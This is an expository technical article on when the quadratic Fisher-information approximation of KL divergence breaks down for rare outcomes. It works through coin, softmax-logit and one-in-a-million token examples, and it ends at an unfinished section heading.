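# When quadratic approximations of KL divergence break down near rare outcomes

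## KL divergence, Fisher information and the quadratic approximation

The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence measures how much one probability distribution differs from another. Statisticians and machine-learning researchers use it to compare a distribution before some change, P, with the distribution after it, Q. When P and Q are close, they usually replace the exact divergence with a simpler quadratic expression in the size of the change, with coefficients from the Fisher information matrix. This approximation is very accurate for nearby distributions, but it is less obvious which distributions count as nearby. Suppose further training raises the probability that a language model produces some output from one in a million to one in a hundred. Less than one percent of the total probability has moved, but the output has become ten thousand times more likely, and such a large relative change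 can make the quadratic approximation badly wrong.

According to Strimmer Lab's *Local divergence*, a chapter of online statistics notes, Ronald Fisher introduced his information matrix in 1925 to measure the precision of an estimator, and C. Radhakrishna Rao showed in 1945 that it also measures local distance between distributions. KL divergence came later, when Kullback and Leibler (1951) generalized Claude Shannon's definition of information in *On information and sufficiency*. They remarked that Fisher's concept was quite different from theirs, "although the two are not unrelated". They are related because Fisher information is the second derivative of KL divergence at the point where the two distributions coincide.

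### The divergence and its two directions

For a finite set of outcomes x, the divergence comes in two versions:

KL(old‖new) = Σ P(x) ln [P(x)/Q(x)]

KL(new‖old) = Σ Q(x) ln [Q(x)/P(x)]

KL(old‖new) and KL(new‖old) both average the logarithm of a ratio of probabilities. KL(old‖new) weights each outcome by its probability before the change, and KL(new‖old) weights it by its probability after the change. The result is in nats if the logarithms are natural and in bits if they are base 2. One bit is ln 2 nats, or about 0.693 nats.

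In data compression, KL(old‖new) is the expected extra code length per outcome when messages come from the old distribution P but the code was designed for the new distribution Q. The best code for P uses about −ln P(x) nats for outcome x, so common outcomes get short codewords and rare ones get long codewords. The code for Q uses about −ln Q(x) nats instead. Suppose three outcomes have old probabilities 1/2, 1/4 and 1/4, and new probabilities 1/4, 1/4 and 1/2. The code for Q uses codewords of 2, 2 and 1 bits, which average 1.75 bits on messages from P. The best code for P averages 1.5 bits. The divergence is the difference, 0.25 bits or about 0.173 nats.

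This interpretation also explains why the divergence can be infinite. If the new distribution gives zero probability to an outcome that the old one allows, the new distribution's code has no finite codeword for that outcome, so KL(old‖new) is infinite however rarely the outcome occurs. KL(new‖old) may still be small. For example, if a two-headed coin replaces a fair one, KL(old‖new) is infinite because the old coin could land tails, but KL(new‖old) is only ln 2.

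### Deriving the quadratic

Let p_θ be a family of distributions that varies smoothly with a number θ, such as a coin's probability of heads. Set P = p_θ and Q = p_(θ+e), where e is the change. The derivation needs one more object, the score, which is the derivative of the log-probability with respect to θ:

s(x) = d/dθ ln p_θ(x) = p′(x)/p(x)

The score is the rate at which an outcome's probability changes, as a fraction of that probability. A Taylor expansion of the new log-probability around the old one gives

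ln Q(x) ≈ ln P(x) + e·s(x) + ½e²·s′(x)

where s′ is the derivative of the score with respect to θ. KL(old‖new) is the average under P of ln P(x) − ln Q(x), so

KL(old‖new) ≈ −e·E[s] − ½e²·E[s′]

The constant term has already vanished because ln P(x) cancels. The linear term vanishes too, because the score has mean zero under P. Its mean, E[s], is the sum of p(x) · p′(x)/p(x), which simplifies to the sum of p′(x), and this is 0 because probabilities always add up to 1. Strimmer Lab argues more briefly that the divergence is never negative and equals zero at e = 0, so it has a minimum there and its slope must be zero.

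That leaves the quadratic term. Differentiating the score gives s′ = p″/p − s². The average of p″/p is zero for the same reason as before, since the second derivatives of the probabilities also add up to 0. What remains is −E[s′] = E[s²], and this is the Fisher information, I(θ). Because the score has mean zero, it is also the variance of the score. The approximation is therefore

KL(old‖new) ≈ ½ I(θ) e²

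With several parameters, e becomes a vector, the variance becomes the covariance matrix F of the score, and the formula reads ½ eᵀFe.

Nothing so far covers KL(new‖old), but adding the two divergences settles it. Their sum is exactly

Σ [Q(x) − P(x)] · [ln Q(x) − ln P(x)]

To leading order the first bracket is e·p(x)·s(x) and the second is e·s(x), so the sum is close to e²·E[s²], or I(θ)e². KL(old‖new) is half of that, so KL(new‖old) must be the other half. The two directions therefore agree to second order for close distributions, though they can differ by an infinite amount for distant ones. Grosse (2013), in *Fisher information*, suggests teaching the subject starting from this second derivative instead of the usual formulas about confidence intervals. *Why On-Policy Distillation Sometimes Fails* (2026) applies the same fact to distillation, in which a student model learns to imitate a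 teacher. Where student and teacher coincide, both directions have the same Fisher matrix as their second derivative.

### A fair coin

For a coin with probability θ of heads, the score is 1/θ on heads and −1/(1−θ) on tails. The Fisher information is the average squared score, 1/(θ(1−θ)), so changing θ by a small amount e gives a divergence of about e²/(2θ(1−θ)). A fair coin has Fisher information 4, so the divergence between it and a coin with heads probability 0.5 + e should be about 2e² in either direction.

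For a fair coin whose probability of heads changes by e, KL(old‖new) is exactly −½ ln(1 − 4e²), and the quadratic approximation is 2e². When e = 0.05, the probability of heads rises from 50% to 55%. The approximation gives 0.005 nats, while the exact values are 0.005025 for KL(old‖new) and 0.005008 for KL(new‖old).

| Change e | 2e² | KL(old‖new) | KL(new‖old) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 0.001250 | 0.001252 | 0.001251 |
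| 0.05 | 0.005000 | 0.005025 | 0.005008 |
| 0.25 | 0.1250 | 0.1438 | 0.1308 |
| 0.4 | 0.3200 | 0.5108 | 0.3681 |

At e = 0.05, the approximation is half a percent below KL(old‖new), and halving e reduces the shortfall to an eighth of a percent. The approximation gets worse as e grows. At e = 0.4, it is more than a third below KL(old‖new). As e approaches 0.5, where the coin always lands heads, the approximation approaches 0.5 while KL(old‖new) grows without limit.

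The quadratic approximation is unusually accurate for a fair coin, because the coin's symmetry removes the cubic term from the error. For a normal distribution with fixed standard deviation σ, the approximation is exact. If the mean shifts by e, the divergence in either direction is e²/(2σ²), however large the shift. People whose intuition comes from normal distributions will therefore tend to trust the approximation more than they should.

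### Logits and softmax

A language model does not output probabilities directly. For each possible next token (a word or a piece of one) it outputs a real number z_j, the logit, and the softmax function turns the logits into probabilities:

p_j = exp(z_j) / Σ_k exp(z_k)

Raising a token's logit by 1 multiplies its odds against all the other tokens by about 2.7. Adding the same constant to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged.

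With logits as the parameters, the score for logit j is 1 − p_j if token j occurs and −p_j if it does not. The covariance matrix of these scores is diag(p) − ppᵀ, where diag(p) has the probabilities on its diagonal and ppᵀ is the outer product of the probability vector with itself. *Capacity, Responsiveness and Alignment* (2026) derives the quadratic approximation of KL(old‖new) with this matrix, to measure the effect of small interventions on a model's internal activity. *Unifying and Beyond the Theory of Pervasive Capability Degradation in LLM Post-training* (2026) derives it for KL(new‖old), as part of an account of why models lose abilities during fine-tuning. The quadratic is half the variance of the logit changes, with each token weighted by its old probability. It is zero when the same constant is added to every logit, which leaves the probabilities unchanged.

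A coin's distribution can be described by a single logit, the log-odds ln(θ/(1−θ)). Strimmer Lab shows that the Fisher information in this coordinate is θ(1−θ), the reciprocal of its value when the parameter is the probability θ. For a fair coin, it is 4 in probability and ¼ in log-odds, because a small change in probability corresponds to a change four times as large in log-odds. The two quadratic approximations agree only in the limit of small changes.

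### What stays fixed in the limit

van Erven and Harremoës (2012), in *Rényi Divergence and Kullback-Leibler Divergence*, state the result as a limit. For a parameter θ in the interior of its range,

KL(old‖new) / e² → ½ I(θ) as e → 0

Here θ is fixed, so P is fixed and only Q varies. For a given P with positive Fisher information and a tolerance of, say, one percent, there is a threshold such that every smaller change keeps the relative error within the tolerance. For the fair coin and KL(old‖new), this threshold is about e = 0.07. The limit does not give one threshold that works for every P. If P also changes as e shrinks, with some outcome becoming rarer, the threshold can shrink just as fast as e, and the limit no longer guarantees that the relative error becomes small.

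The result also needs regularity conditions. Van Erven and Harremoës ask only for a "sufficiently regular" parametrization, a phrase that covers several separate requirements.

One condition for the quadratic approximation is common support, which means that every distribution in the family allows the same outcomes. A family lacks it if, for example, its members are shifted copies of a density that rises smoothly from zero at 0 and falls back to zero at 2. *Local behavior for parametrized family*, lecture notes from the Indian Institute of Science, points out that the Fisher information of such a family can be finite while KL(old‖new) is infinite for every shift to the right, however slight. The divergence is infinite because the old density puts some probability on a sliver at the left end, where the new density puts none. When the Fisher information is finite, the quadratic approximation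 still gives a small finite value for a small shift.

The old distribution must also be an interior point, meaning that it can change slightly in any direction. If an outcome has probability exactly 0 and the change raises it to e, KL(old‖new) is −ln(1−e). For small e this is close to e, so the divergence is approximately linear in the change, and KL(new‖old) is infinite. IISc's *Local behavior of divergence* proves that, when a little of one distribution is mixed into another, the linear term of KL(old‖new) vanishes exactly when the added distribution puts no probability where the old one has none.

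Finally, the probabilities must vary smoothly enough that derivatives can pass through the sum over outcomes, a step the derivation used twice. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* (2025) lists this assumption alongside common support before using the quadratic. IISc's *f-divergences for parametrized families* gives a precise version. Each outcome contributes the largest squared rate of change of its probability near P, divided by its old probability, and the sum of these terms must be finite. A rare outcome whose probability changes quickly therefore adds a lot to the sum.

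A softmax over a finite vocabulary meets all of these conditions in its logits, because every token has positive probability, no point lies on a boundary, and the function is smooth. The conditions hold even when a token's probability is one in a million. They guarantee that the quadratic approximation is accurate for small enough changes, but they don't establish whether a given change is small enough.

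Natural-gradient training, trust-region reinforcement learning and penalties that keep a model near its old behaviour all rely on the quadratic approximation. Grosse explains that natural-gradient training computes gradients after stretching the parameter space according to the Fisher matrix. In trust-region reinforcement learning, according to *Local Guidance, Global Impact* (2026), a limit on KL implicitly limits the Fisher quadratic when policy changes are small. *FisherEdit* (2026), a method for editing a language model's knowledge, includes a penalty that uses the diagonal of the Fisher matrix as a computable substitute for KL(old‖new).

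Many derivations leave the error of the quadratic approximation as "higher-order terms", but *TeamTR* (2026), a paper on fine-tuning several cooperating language-model agents, bounds it explicitly. If the third derivative of KL(new‖old) stays below a constant B in every direction, a parameter change of length r produces an absolute error of at most Br³/6. Dividing this bound by the quadratic estimate gives a relative error of at most Br/(3λ), where λ is the Fisher information along the direction of the change. For the logit of a one-in-a-million output, λ is about one millionth, so an error that looks negligible in nats can still be larger than the quadratic estimate.

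## When the approximation holds: the relative change in each probability

Whether a change is small enough for the quadratic approximation depends on the probability ratio u = Q(x)/P(x), which is the new probability of an outcome divided by its old probability. KL(old‖new) is the average of −ln u under P. The average of u − 1 under P is zero, because both distributions add up to 1, so including it in each term leaves the total unchanged:

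KL(old‖new) = Σ P(x) · (u − 1 − ln u)

With the probabilities themselves as parameters, the quadratic approximation is half the chi-square divergence, Σ (Q−P)²/P. Since Q − P equals P(u − 1), this becomes

quadratic = Σ P(x) · (u − 1)²/2

In both sums, an outcome contributes zero if it keeps its old probability and a positive amount otherwise. Language-model training uses the exact expression in this form. *KDRL* (2025), which combines distillation with reinforcement learning, lists it as the "k3" estimator of KL. The estimator averages the expression over tokens that the student model samples, with u as the teacher's probability divided by the student's.

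Both sums weight each outcome x by P(x), so they can differ only because u − 1 − ln u differs from (u − 1)²/2.

| Ratio u | u − 1 − ln u | (u − 1)²/2 | Quadratic ÷ exact |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 3.615 | 0.490 | 0.14 |
| 0.5 | 0.193 | 0.125 | 0.65 |
| 0.9 | 0.00536 | 0.00500 | 0.93 |
| 1.1 | 0.00469 | 0.00500 | 1.07 |
| 2 | 0.307 | 0.500 | 1.63 |
| 10 | 6.70 | 40.5 | 6.0 |
| 1000 | 992 | 499,000 | 503 |

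Near u = 1, the quadratic term's relative error is about two thirds of the relative change in probability, so the term is about 7% too high after a 10% rise and about 7% too low after a 10% fall. For large u, the quadratic term grows like u², while the exact term grows only like u. As an outcome's probability falls toward zero, the exact term grows without limit, but the quadratic term never exceeds one half.

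Because the weights are the same, the ratio of the two totals lies between the smallest and largest ratios for single outcomes. So if no probability changes by more than 10% of its old value, the quadratic is within about 7% of KL(old‖new), no matter how many outcomes there are or how rare they are.

A limit on absolute changes gives no such guarantee. *Relative Entropy and Statistics* (2008) compares KL(new‖old) with the quadratic for several coins. When the probability of heads goes from 0.5 to 0.7, the exact value is 0.0823 and the quadratic is 0.08, 3% too low. When it goes from 0.7 to 0.5, the exact value is 0.0872 (the table misprints it as 0.0822) and the quadratic is 0.095, 9% too high. The absolute change is 0.2 both times, but in the second case tails starts at only 0.3 and becomes 1.67 times as likely.

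### An outcome that doubles from an ever smaller start

Suppose an outcome's probability goes from z to 2z, and the total probability of all other outcomes goes from 1 − z to 1 − 2z. The change moves only probability z, so the two distributions become arbitrarily close as z shrinks. But the rare outcome has u = 2 however small z is.

| z | KL(old‖new) | Quadratic | Exact ÷ quadratic | Difference |
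|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.0367 | 0.0556 | 0.660 | 0.0189 |
| 0.01 | 0.00312 | 0.00505 | 0.618 | 0.00193 |
| 0.001 | 0.000307 | 0.000501 | 0.614 | 0.000193 |
| 0.000001 | 3.07 × 10⁻⁷ | 5.00 × 10⁻⁷ | 0.614 | 1.93 × 10⁻⁷ |

For small z, the other outcomes have probability ratios close to 1 and together contribute only about z²/2. The rare outcome contributes z(1 − ln 2), or about 0.307z, to the exact value and z/2 to the quadratic. As z shrinks, the ratio of the exact value to the quadratic therefore tends to 2(1 − ln 2), or about 0.614, rather than 1. If the rare outcome becomes ten times as likely instead of twice as likely, the limit is about 0.165.

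This does not contradict the limit theorem, which keeps the old distribution fixed. *Information Theory and Statistics*, a tutorial, proves the theorem by writing the error for each outcome as ε(u) · (Q−P)²/P, where ε(u) goes to zero as u goes to 1. For KL(old‖new) and u = 2, ε is −0.193 whatever the value of z. The tutorial adds that the old distribution may also vary, as long as its probabilities all stay above some fixed positive number, and that the theorem is false without this restriction. The restriction helps because it ensures that small absolute changes are also small relative changes. If every old probability is at least m, an absolute change below m/10 keeps every ratio within 10% of 1.

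Local approximations in information theory often satisfy this requirement by construction. *Linear Information Coupling Problems* (Huang and Zheng, 2012) sets Q = P + εJ, where P and J are fixed and ε shrinks. Each ratio is then 1 + εJ/P, which goes to 1 as long as P is positive everywhere. IISc's *lecture 20* proves a similar limit for mixtures. If the new distribution is the old one mixed with a small weight λ of another, KL(new‖old) divided by λ² tends to half the chi-square divergence between the other distribution and the old one, provided that divergence is finite. λ can still need to be very small. If the old distribution gives an outcome probability one in a million and the other distribution gives it one half, λ must be below about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to keep that outcome's ratio below 1.1.

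### Absolute error and relative error

The ratio matters even when the outcome is rare. The formula multiplies its error by P(x), so the absolute error goes to zero as P(x) does. In the table above, it falls from 0.0189 nats to less than a millionth of a nat. But the divergence goes to zero at the same rate, so the relative error doesn't shrink, and the quadratic is still 63% too high in the limit.

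Some uses only need a small absolute error. *TROLL* (2025), a method that limits how far reinforcement learning can move a language model in one update, saves computation by leaving most of the vocabulary out of its KL calculation. Its worked example keeps 256 of 151,936 tokens, and the rest hold at most 0.00001 of the probability. Even if the other distribution gives the omitted tokens about the smallest probability the number format can represent, they add at most about 0.00076 nats. The method aims to keep the divergence below 0.05, so the true value can't exceed about 0.0508. With a limit of 0.0005, the same error bound would be larger than the limit.

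Comparing small divergences requires relative accuracy. *The KL Divergence Is Never Negative, Except in PyTorch* (2026) reports that a standard PyTorch function underestimated the mean KL between a language model and two nearly identical 8-bit compressed copies by 19.0% and 4.4%. People use such measurements to choose which layers to protect from compression. In one setting, a low-precision calculation selected four wrong layers, which raised the resulting model's true KL by 9.8%. These errors came from numerical rounding, but a Taylor error of the same relative size could also change the ranking of layers.

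Relative accuracy also matters for repeated observations, because the divergences of independent draws add up. If a one-in-a-million outcome doubles in probability, the error for one draw is only 1.93 × 10⁻⁷ nats. Over ten million draws, the exact divergence is 3.07 nats and the quadratic approximation gives 5.00. Relative accuracy is also needed in a proof that bounds one divergence by a constant multiple of another. A published proof about latent variables failed because it shrank probabilities together with the changes in them.

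### Why more Taylor terms do not help

The quadratic is the start of a Taylor series in u − 1:

u − 1 − ln u = (u−1)²/2 − (u−1)³/3 + (u−1)⁴/4 − …

The logarithm has a singularity at u = 0, a distance of 1 from the series' center at u = 1, so the series diverges for every u above 2. At u = 3, the exact value is 0.901, but the first four partial sums are 2, −0.67, 3.33 and −3.07. At u = 2, the series converges slowly to 0.307, with first partial sums of 0.5, 0.167, 0.417 and 0.217.

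*On the Chi square and higher-order Chi distances for approximating f-divergences* (Nielsen and Nock, 2013) averages this series over a whole distribution. Its example changes the mean of a Poisson distribution, a standard model for counts, from 0.6 to 0.3. No count becomes more than 1.35 times as likely, so the series converges. The exact KL divergence is 0.116. The sum reaches 0.081 after the squared term, 0.102 after the fourth-power term and 0.115 after the fifteenth-power term.

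If the mean rises from 0.3 to 0.6 instead, a count of two becomes almost three times as likely, and the ratio of new to old probability doubles with each higher count. KL(old‖new) is 0.092, but the sum of the series is 0.175 after the squared term, −0.249 after the cubed term and 4.48 after the fourth-power term. Nielsen and Nock state the series for any finite divergence, but this example shows that a finite divergence isn't enough for the series to converge. Their bound on the error of a truncated series requires all the probability ratios to lie between fixed limits, which is a suitable condition.

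### How much of the total the rare outcome supplies

The approximation can still be accurate when the ratios for some outcomes are far from 1, as long as those outcomes contribute little to the total. Suppose one outcome starts at one in a million, and a common outcome rises from 0.5 to 0.55. Most of the remaining probability belongs to a second common outcome, which falls to make room. The two common outcomes together contribute about 0.005 nats.

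| New probability of the rare outcome | Its share of the quadratic, in nats | Total quadratic | Total KL(old‖new) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.000001 (unchanged) | 0 | 0.00500 | 0.00503 |
| 0.00001 | 0.00004 | 0.00504 | 0.00503 |
| 0.0001 | 0.0049 | 0.0099 | 0.0051 |
| 0.001 | 0.499 | 0.504 | 0.0061 |

When the rare outcome becomes ten times likelier, its own quadratic term is six times too large, but the quadratic total is correct to within 0.2%. When it becomes a hundred times likelier, its term makes up about half of the total, which is almost twice the exact value. When it becomes a thousand times likelier, the total is 82 times too large.

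To state the condition precisely, let a be the share of KL(old‖new) that comes from outcomes with ratios far from 1, and let b be their share of the quadratic. Let r be the quadratic divided by the exact value when both include only the remaining outcomes. Then

quadratic ÷ KL(old‖new) = r · (1 − a)/(1 − b)

The remaining outcomes have ratios near 1, so r is near 1. The approximation is therefore accurate if a and b are both small. If either is large, it can be accurate only if overestimates for some outcomes happen to cancel underestimates for others. In the example with a hundredfold rise, a is 2% and b is 49%. The rare outcome can become more than 30 times as likely before b reaches 10%.

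The quadratic share b is larger than the exact share a when a probability rises, so b gives the earlier warning in that case, but a is larger when a probability falls. For example, if the third outcome instead starts at 0.001 and falls to 10⁻¹², while the first still goes from 0.5 to 0.55, the third outcome adds 0.0005 to the quadratic but 0.0197 to KL(old‖new). The total quadratic is then 0.0054 and the exact divergence is 0.0246, so the quadratic misses almost four fifths of the divergence.

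The shares also add up across outcomes. If a thousand tokens each go from a probability of one in a million to one in a hundred thousand, together they add about 0.04 to the quadratic, eight times the contribution of the common outcomes. A language model's vocabulary has many thousands of rare tokens, so checking them one at a time can miss their combined effect.

A small total divergence does not show that the condition holds. With KL(old‖new) at 0.005 nats, a one-in-a-million outcome can still become about 5,000 times more likely. *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (2025) reports that penalties for different divergences gave similar results when training an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model on mathematics problems. The paper speculates that KL(old‖new) and KL(new‖old) were nearly equal because training stayed at low KL. That may well be true of those runs,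 but low KL alone does not guarantee that the two are close. In the last row of the table above, KL(old‖new) is 0.0061 nats, while KL(new‖old) is 0.0110, nearly twice as large.

### Error terms in parameters and in probability ratios

Papers that use the quadratic often bound its error by a constant times the cube of the parameter change, O(‖Δθ‖³), as *TeamTR* does. *Stabilizing Policy Gradients for Sample-Efficient Reinforcement Learning in LLM Reasoning* uses such a term and calls it "often negligible". The constant depends on how quickly the Fisher matrix can change with the parameters. For an outcome with small probability z, with that probability as the parameter, the Fisher information is about 1/z and changes at a rate of about 1/z². If the probability doubles, the parameter change is z and the quadratic is z/2. The cube of the change, z³, is much smaller, but multiplying it by a constant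 of order 1/z² gives an error of order z, the same order as the quadratic.

The same thing happens within a single line of *Relative Entropy and Statistics*, which gives the error first as the order of the sum of (Q−P)³/P² and then as O(‖Q−P‖³). In the doubling example, the sum of (Q−P)³/P² is about z, while the cube of the distance is of order z³. The second form is valid for a fixed P, but the division by P² is hidden in its constant.

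In *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models*, Entesari, Zhang and colleagues (2026) add a vector to a model's internal state just before its output layer. Their quadratic approximation of the KL divergence has an error on the order of the cube of the vector's length. They note that either the divergence or the approximation can be the larger of the two. Both are at most half the squared length of the resulting change in the logits. This bound always holds, but it does not depend on how rare a token is. If the logit of a one-in-a-million token is raised by 0.7, the bound is about 0.24 nats, while the actual KL(new‖old) is about 4 × 10⁻⁷ nats.

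Logits are a partial exception to the problem with parameter distance. *JuDi* (2026) compares two models' token probabilities and gives an approximation error that is cubic in the difference between their logits. A token's log-ratio, ln u, equals its logit change minus a constant shared by all tokens, so small logit changes keep every ratio near 1. For other parameters, such as a network's weights, the length of the change does not directly show how much any probability ratio moves.

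Yu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Relative Score Policy Optimization for Diffusion Language Models*, assume that every log-ratio is small. They then approximate KL in either direction by half the variance of ln u under P, with an error on the order of the cube of the largest absolute log-ratio. If a rare outcome's probability doubles, its log-ratio is ln 2, or 0.693, however small z becomes, so the error term doesn't shrink and the assumption visibly fails. When the assumption holds, it also limits the relative error to roughly a third of the largest absolute log-ratio for KL(old‖new) and two thirds for KL(new‖old).

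The largest log-ratio can be too strict a test because it doesn't account for how much each outcome contributes. The one-in-a-million outcome that became ten times more likely had a log-ratio of 2.3, but the quadratic was still correct to within 0.2%. *Sample complexity of weak-signal latent-variable models* (2026) uses a measure that also accounts for rarity. Its proof bounds the error in KL(new‖old) by a constant times the average of |u − 1|³ under P, and assumes the probability ratios are controlled well enough that this average shrinks faster than the quadratic. In the doubling example, the average is about z, twice the quadratic, so that assumption fails too.

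## How the choice of coordinates changes the size and sign of the error

The quadratic in the doubling and hundredfold examples takes the probabilities themselves as coordinates. The square roots of the probabilities, or their logarithms, describe a distribution equally well, and each choice gives a different quadratic approximation to the same KL divergence:

probabilities: ½ Σ (Q − P)²/P

square roots: 2 Σ (√Q − √P)²

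log-probabilities: ½ Σ P · (ln u)²

The quadratic approximation to KL divergence is half the chi-square divergence in the coordinate p and half the mean squared log-ratio in ln p. In √p, it is twice the squared Hellinger distance, Σ (√Q − √P)². The factor of 2 comes from the Fisher information. If r = √p, then ln p = 2 ln r, so the score with respect to r is 2/r. The average squared score is r² · 4/r² = 4, and the quadratic approximation uses half of that, or 2.

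All three agree with KL to second order. *f-Divergence*, a set of lecture notes, proves a general version of this result. When two distributions are close, a divergence that averages a convex function f of their probability ratio is approximately f″(1)/2 times the chi-square divergence. In a blog post on estimating KL from samples, Schulman applies the same reasoning to the half mean squared log-ratio, where f(x) = ½(ln x)². This function is convex only up to x = e, or about 2.7. The second-order agreement still holds, but beyond x = e the function grows more and more slowly, while the functions for both directions of KL keep growing at least in proportion to x.

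The table gives a single outcome's contribution divided by its old probability. For KL(new‖old), the exact contribution is u ln u − u + 1, where the −u + 1 part averages to zero, as before.

| Ratio u | Log-probabilities | KL(old‖new) | Square roots | KL(new‖old) | Probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.65 | 1.40 | 0.935 | 0.670 | 0.405 |
| 1.1 | 0.00454 | 0.00469 | 0.00476 | 0.00484 | 0.00500 |
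| 10 | 2.65 | 6.70 | 9.35 | 14.03 | 40.5 |
| 100 | 10.6 | 94.4 | 162 | 362 | 4,900 |

After a 10% rise, all five values are within about 10% of each other. After a tenfold rise, the quadratic in probability is 15 times as large as the quadratic in log-probability, and after a hundredfold rise it is more than 460 times as large.

The values increase from left to right when u is above 1 and decrease when u is below 1. Expanded in powers of L = ln u, all five values begin with L²/2, and their cubic terms, from left to right, are 0, L³/6, L³/4, L³/3 and L³/2. The order reverses because L³ is positive when u is above 1 and negative when u is below 1. These leading terms don't determine the order for large changes, but comparing derivatives shows that it still holds.

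Both exact values therefore always lie between the log-probability and probability quadratics, which gives a quick way to check the approximation. If the two quadratics agree to within 10% for every outcome, each one's total is within 10% of both exact divergences. Comparing only the totals is less reliable, because errors from rises and falls in probability can cancel.

The square-root quadratic is the most accurate of the three for small changes. For a single outcome it always lies between the two exact values, but its total over all outcomes can fall outside that range. For example, if the probabilities of two outcomes change from 0.9 and 0.1 to 0.1 and 0.9, KL is 1.76 in both directions and the square-root quadratic is 1.60.

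### From one in a million to one in a hundred

Suppose a language model produces some output with probability 0.000001, and further training raises this to 0.01. All other outputs shrink by the same factor, so they behave like a single outcome whose probability goes from 0.999999 to 0.99. The exact divergences are

KL(new‖old) = 0.01 · ln(10,000) + 0.99 · ln(0.99/0.999999) = 0.0921 − 0.0099 = 0.0822

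KL(old‖new) = 0.000001 · ln(1/10,000) + 0.999999 · ln(0.999999/0.99) = 0.0100

The probability quadratic is

½ · 0.009999² · (1/0.000001 + 1/0.999999) = 49.99

In square roots, the rare output goes from 0.001 to 0.1 and the rest from almost exactly 1 to 0.995:

2 · [(0.1 − 0.001)² + (0.995 − 1)²] = 0.0197

In logits, the output's log-odds go from −13.82 to −4.60, a change of 9.22. The Fisher information at the start is p(1−p), or about one millionth:

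½ · 0.000001 · 9.22² = 0.0000425

The probability quadratic is about 5,000 times KL(old‖new) and 600 times KL(new‖old). The logit quadratic is too small, by a factor of about 240 for KL(old‖new) and 1,900 for KL(new‖old). The square-root quadratic is twice KL(old‖new) and a quarter of KL(new‖old), which is a poor approximation but the right order of magnitude.

Half the mean squared log-ratio is 0.0000929, more than twice the logit quadratic, because the logit quadratic uses the variance of the log-ratio instead of its mean square. The mean log-ratio under P is −KL(old‖new), so the two differ by exactly half the square of KL(old‖new), which is 0.00005 here. This difference is negligible for small changes.

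### Why the logit quadratic misses the rise

*Demystifying When Pruning Works via Representation Hierarchies* (2026) derives the logit quadratic for language models that have lost some of their components, starting from an exact formula. If X is the change in each token's logit and E averages under the old distribution, then

KL(old‖new) = ln E[exp(X)] − E[X]

When only one logit changes, by an amount d, and its token has a small old probability p, KL(old‖new) is close to p(eᵈ − 1 − d) as long as the new probability is also small. The quadratic approximation replaces eᵈ − 1 − d with d²/2. For d = 9.22, eᵈ − 1 − d is about 10,100, while d²/2 is 42.5.

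The Taylor series in log-odds converges here, unlike the series in probabilities. *Ghosts of Softmax* (Sao, 2026) calculates how large a step can be before the series for a softmax loss diverges. With two outcomes, the limit on the change in log-odds is √(g² + π²), where g is the initial gap between the logits. In the example this limit is 14.2, well above the actual change, d = 9.22. But the d⁹ term is the largest, about 31 times the quadratic term, and the sum through d¹³ is still 8% too low. Sao treats derivatives as reliable predictors for steps inside the limit, which is true only with enough derivatives.

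Sao also gives a stricter limit for any number of outcomes, which is that the largest and smallest logit changes must differ by less than π. Meeting this limit doesn't make the quadratic accurate. If a rare token's logit rises by 3, the exact contribution to KL(old‖new) is about 16.1 per unit of old probability, but the quadratic gives 4.5.

A rarer starting point makes the logit quadratic worse. If the output starts at a probability of one in a billion and still ends at 0.01, KL(new‖old) increases from 0.082 to 0.151, but the logit quadratic drops to 0.00000013. The probability quadratic reaches 50,000. *Dynamics of Protected State Evolution* (2026) points out that changes to rare tokens' logits can produce arbitrarily little KL. For a logit change of fixed size, this is true of the exact divergence too. Here the logit change grows as the starting probability falls, and only the logit quadratic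 goes to zero.

In *The Smallest Singular Directions of the Unembedding Matter Disproportionately for Next-Token Prediction*, Xu (2026) rewrites the logit quadratic as a sum over pairs of tokens. Each pair contributes half the squared change in the difference between its two logits, times the product of their old probabilities. If "cup" and "glass" each have probability one half, raising one logit by ε and lowering the other by ε contributes ε²/2. The same changes to two improbable tokens contribute almost nothing. This weighting suits Xu's aim of finding the internal directions that matter for choosing among plausible tokens. Xu also measures exact KL(old‖new), which would reflect an improbable token becoming plausible.

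The quadratic is riskier as a penalty for changing a model. *VERPO* (2026), a reinforcement-learning method for language models, uses it to scale down proposed corrections that would move the model's predictions too far. Its derivation assumes a small step in the logits. If a large step raised a rare token's logit, the quadratic would greatly underestimate the KL divergence.

One can still bound KL by a multiple of the logit quadratic, but the multiple may be very large. *Provable and Practical In-Context Policy Optimization for Self-Improvement* (Yu, Yang and colleagues, 2026) proves such a bound for policies that spread a share γ of their probability evenly over K actions. Each action then has probability at least γ/K, and the multiple is K/(4γ). If the minimum probability γ/K is one in a million, the multiple is 250,000.

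### A fall reverses the errors

Suppose further training instead lowers the output's probability from 0.01 to 0.000001. The two directions of KL swap values. The square-root quadratic is symmetric, so it stays the same, but the other two quadratics take very different values.

| | Rise from 0.000001 to 0.01 | Fall from 0.01 to 0.000001 |
|---|---|---|
| KL(old‖new) | 0.0100 | 0.0822 |
| KL(new‖old) | 0.0822 | 0.0100 |
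| Probability quadratic | 49.99 | 0.00505 |
| Square-root quadratic | 0.0197 | 0.0197 |
| Logit quadratic | 0.0000425 | 0.421 |

For the fall in probability, the probability quadratic is half of KL(new‖old) and a sixteenth of KL(old‖new). The logit quadratic is 42 times KL(new‖old) and five times KL(old‖new). So whether the quadratic approximation overestimates KL depends on the coordinates and the direction of the change.

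The right-hand column also gives the quadratic approximations for the rise when the Fisher information is computed from the new distribution instead of the old one. Huang and Zheng observe that dividing by Q instead of P in the chi-square formula changes only higher-order terms. That is correct in their setting, where P is fixed and the change shrinks. But in the one-in-a-million example, this substitution reduces the result from 49.99 to 0.00505, a factor of 9,900.

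Taking the Fisher information from the new distribution can make the estimate shrink as the change grows. *On the Hauck-Donner Effect in Wald Tests* (Yee, 2020) studies this problem in the Wald test, which divides a squared change in log-odds by its estimated variance. Most software calculates that variance at the fitted value, not under the hypothesis of no change. Yee's example compares two groups of 100 people, with 25 successes in the first. As successes in the second group rise from 91 to 99, the Wald statistic falls from 66 to 30, although the groups have moved further apart. As the success rate approaches 100%, the log-odds change quickly, but their Fisher information shrinks even faster. The likelihood-ratio statistic, which uses the exact log-probabilities, rises from 99 to 142, and Yee proves that it cannot show this reversal.

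### Fisher information along the path

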